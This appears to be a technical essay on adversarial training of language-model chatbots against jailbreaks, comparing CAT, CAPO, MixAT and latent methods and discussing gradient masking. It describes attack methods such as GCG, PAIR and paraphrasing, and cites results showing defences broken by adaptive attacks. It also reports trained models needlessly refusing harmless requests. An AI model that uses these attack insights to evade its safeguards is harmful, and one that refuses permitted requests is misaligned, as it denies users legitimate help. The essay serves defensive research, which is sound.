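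The perturbed embeddings generally don't correspond to any text, so CAT trains on inputs that no user could type and relies on the robustness carrying over to real text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead perturbed the activations in several hidden layers, expecting this to work better because deeper layers represent text more abstractly.

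### The mixed loss for a chatbot

CAT minimises a loss with three terms:

−a · log P(refusal | attacked request) + b · log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − c · log P(good answer | ordinary request)

The first term rewards refusing the attacked request, and the second penalises the harmful answer the attack is meant to produce. The third, usually called the utility loss, is the loss on clean inputs. Without this third term, a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything.

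Mądry and colleagues could drop the clean-image term from the training loss because the permitted perturbations include leaving the image unchanged. For a chatbot, that argument covers only the harmful requests. The clean examples are harmless requests with different correct answers. Training against even a perfect attack wouldn't make the model useful on them, so training also needs some way to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

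Xhonneux and colleagues copied the weights a = b = 0.5 and c = 1 from R2D2 and used seven ordinary requests for every harmful one. As in the ImageNet recipe, the weights alone don't determine the clean share α. It is 0.5 if training averages the two kinds of request separately, as their formula does, and 0.875 if training averages over the whole batch.

The second term also makes α a poor guide to the balance between the loss terms. Unlike cross-entropy, log P(harmful answer) has no lower bound, so it can dominate the loss at any weight. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with extreme values of this term often stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore cut the gradient of each adversarial term to a thousandth of its size once that term passed a threshold.

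Sheshadri and colleagues used the loss −log(1 − P(harmful answer)), which can't go below zero. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried the same loss and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. The two methods differ in so many other ways that we can't tell why the loss worked in only the first.

Sheshadri and colleagues weighted the adversarial and clean losses equally. For Llama 2, the clean loss was cross-entropy on ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, it was the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the trained model's, which generally preserved the model's abilities better. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) also replaced CAT's cross-entropy with a KL term. This term compares two models on the same ordinary request, unlike the similar penalty in TRADES.

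CAPO, the second method of Xhonneux and colleagues, uses no ordinary requests. It compares the trained model under attack with the original model without an attack, and aims to raise the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer by a fixed factor. At their setting for the Gemma model, that factor is e², or about 7.4. Going past the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from moving toward refusing everything.

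After CAPO training, the small Phi-3 model answered 90% of 40 harmless requests, compared with 65% after CAT and 97.5% before training. None of the three main attacks succeeded against the CAPO-trained model, though a fourth succeeded on 17.5% of harmful requests. The loss therefore does not always need a separate clean term if it ties the model to its original behaviour in another way.

### Robustness and needless refusals

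*MixAT* (2025) combines CAT with changes to the text. It paraphrases about half of the harmful requests, then perturbs the embeddings of all the requests. The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The "any attack" column counts a request if at least one of seven tests succeeded, much as AutoAttack does for images.

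| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Paraphrasing | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no defence | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no defence | 70.0% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
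| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 5.0% | 72.5% | 30.0% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 5.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |

Training against GCG stopped GCG but not paraphrases, and training on embeddings stopped GCG much better than it stopped PAIR. MixAT did well against all of these attacks, including rewriting methods it hadn't trained on. The individual numbers are noisy, though. In the *MixAT* experiments, three runs of PAIR on the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests.

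The models lost little factual knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Zephyr's score fell from 56.2% to 54.8% with CAT and to 55.8% with MixAT. But the models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, which a multiple-choice score may not reflect. Xhonneux and colleagues asked Zephyr 5,700 MMLU questions in its normal chat format. The original model refused none, the CAT version refused 217, and the R2D2 version refused 308.

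Sheshadri and colleagues reported a smaller loss for Llama 3 8B. Averaged over three runs, perturbing both embeddings and activations during training cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. However, *MixAT* reports that its own training runs with Sheshadri and colleagues' code produced Llama 3 models that were less robust than the published one.

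A more recent test was less favourable to training on embeddings. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model is asked to process. In six configurations on Llama 3.1 8B, training on embedding attacks gave no better balance of security and ability than training on fixed text. In one of them, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten cut the attacker's success from 3.3% to 2.2%, still above the fixed-text result, while accuracy on school maths problems fell from 83.0% to 69.7%.

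### The weight that nobody has swept

No published study has varied the clean share for these methods, as the sweep on ImageNet did. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation and how strongly CAPO ties the model to the original, but not the utility weight. Their main text associates larger perturbations with more robustness and less utility, while their appendix describes the opposite. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still separates the adversarial and utility losses and includes an adjustable weight.

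In *MixAT*, α is the share of harmful requests that the method paraphrases, so it can't fill this gap. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 cut the success rate of the combined attacks on Zephyr from 75% to 22.5%. For α from 0.2 to 1, the rate varied between 5% and 20% with no clear trend. The ImageNet sweep showed a similar pattern. MMLU scores barely changed across the *MixAT* sweep. The share of harmless requests answered ranged from 41% to 94%, but three runs at a single setting ranged from 63% to 88%.

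*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives harder examples more weight within the adversarial part. It reports lower attack success than CAT, CAPO and MixAT, with a similar loss of utility. This weighting is closer to MART's weighting of individual images than to a choice of α.

*MixAT* also tests a way to adjust the balance between robustness and ability after training. The method stores the changes from adversarial training in small additional matrices, which a user can multiply by a chosen factor. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ability, while factors above 1 made the model refuse too often.

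### Attacks outside the training set

Gradient masking concerns only errors within the permitted changes. A reworded request isn't a small perturbation of the original embeddings, so it usually lies outside the set that CAT trains on. PAIR can therefore succeed against a CAT model even if the model's gradients are useful. The PGD-trained MNIST network's failure on rotated digits was similar.

Hu and colleagues give an explanation of this kind, arguing that earlier methods search well around each training request but have too few kinds of request, which leaves models vulnerable to simple rewordings. Their method produces more varied harmful prompts using a second language model that can generate requests to fit a given answer. It then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts, as CAT does. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods. This result supports their explanation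 but doesn't test for masking.

They also prove that if the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most e in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the average worst-case loss differs by at most 2Me, where M is a bound on the size of the loss. But their loss contains logarithms of probabilities, which are unbounded unless the probabilities stay away from zero.

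The training data can also teach a shortcut. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that harmful requests in the training sets are mostly commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. Embedding attacks may add another shortcut. CAT perturbs only harmful requests, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it detects traces of a perturbation, which would be similar to label leaking. No study seems to have tested this, and it can't fully explain CAT's results, since GCG uses real tokens and leaves no such traces.

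### Weak searches and misleading gradients

A search over tokens can also fail without any masking. The gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes in an embedding, but replacing a token is a large jump, so the loss at the new token may differ from what the gradient predicts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call current gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

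"The Attacker Moves Second" adapted attacks to each of twelve defences, three of which train the model on adversarial examples. None of the twelve was robust, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The 2018 audit of image defences had also found that defences could fail against attacks adapted to them. The new results don't show that training had masked the gradients, because the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or searches with little computation, which can miss errors in any model.

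Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests without attacking it during training, which provides a useful control. The success rate of GCG, a token attack, fell from 19.7% to 3.9%, while that of PAIR, which rewords requests, rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. A gap between token attacks and rewordings can therefore appear even when training includes no attack that the model could learn to mislead.

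Transferred attacks give no clear sign of masking either. In *MixAT*'s tests, GCG strings computed on other models never did better against an adversarially trained Zephyr model than strings computed on the model itself. But these tests would probably miss masking, because transferred strings were also weak against undefended models. The undefended Zephyr complied with 85% of plain harmful requests but only 50% of those with a transferred string.

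### Testing the gradients in embedding space

Attacks on embeddings allow a more direct comparison with images because they avoid the search over tokens. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the attack's loss went to zero for all their models, so they concluded that gradient obfuscation wasn't a problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". These results rule out gradients that are useless everywhere, as in some distilled networks, but not learned masking within the training limit. Gomes's image networks, which were trained on one-step attacks, also had zero accuracy under unlimited PGD.

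Embedding attacks can also fail because of poor settings. Circuit breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, alter a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. The original evaluation reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for embedding attacks on two models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported 100% on both with an improved embedding attack. As with adversarial logit pairing, the defence had seemed robust because the original test was weak, and gradients could still be used to find the models' errors.

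The clearest evidence of masking in text models concerns classifiers. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* finds that models with badly calibrated confidence can mask their gradients, whether intentionally or not. Adjusting the temperature at test time lets the attacks find adversarial examples again. The effect closely resembles defensive distillation, but the finding doesn't show that chatbots learn masking from the mixed loss.

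One-step training would be the most informative case to examine. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a one-step version of CAPO, and GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version. They took this as a sign that one step might be enough. But they tested the one-step model only against GCG, which also uses gradients, so the drop could come from either robustness or gradient masking.

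They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four models, and the correlation doesn't rule out masking, which could weaken both attacks. A stronger test would compare the one-step and ten-step models under embedding attacks that use many steps, several random starts and the same perturbation limit as in training. It would then compare them under a gradient-free search over the same strings that GCG can use. No published study appears to have done this for a chatbot while also varying the utility weight.
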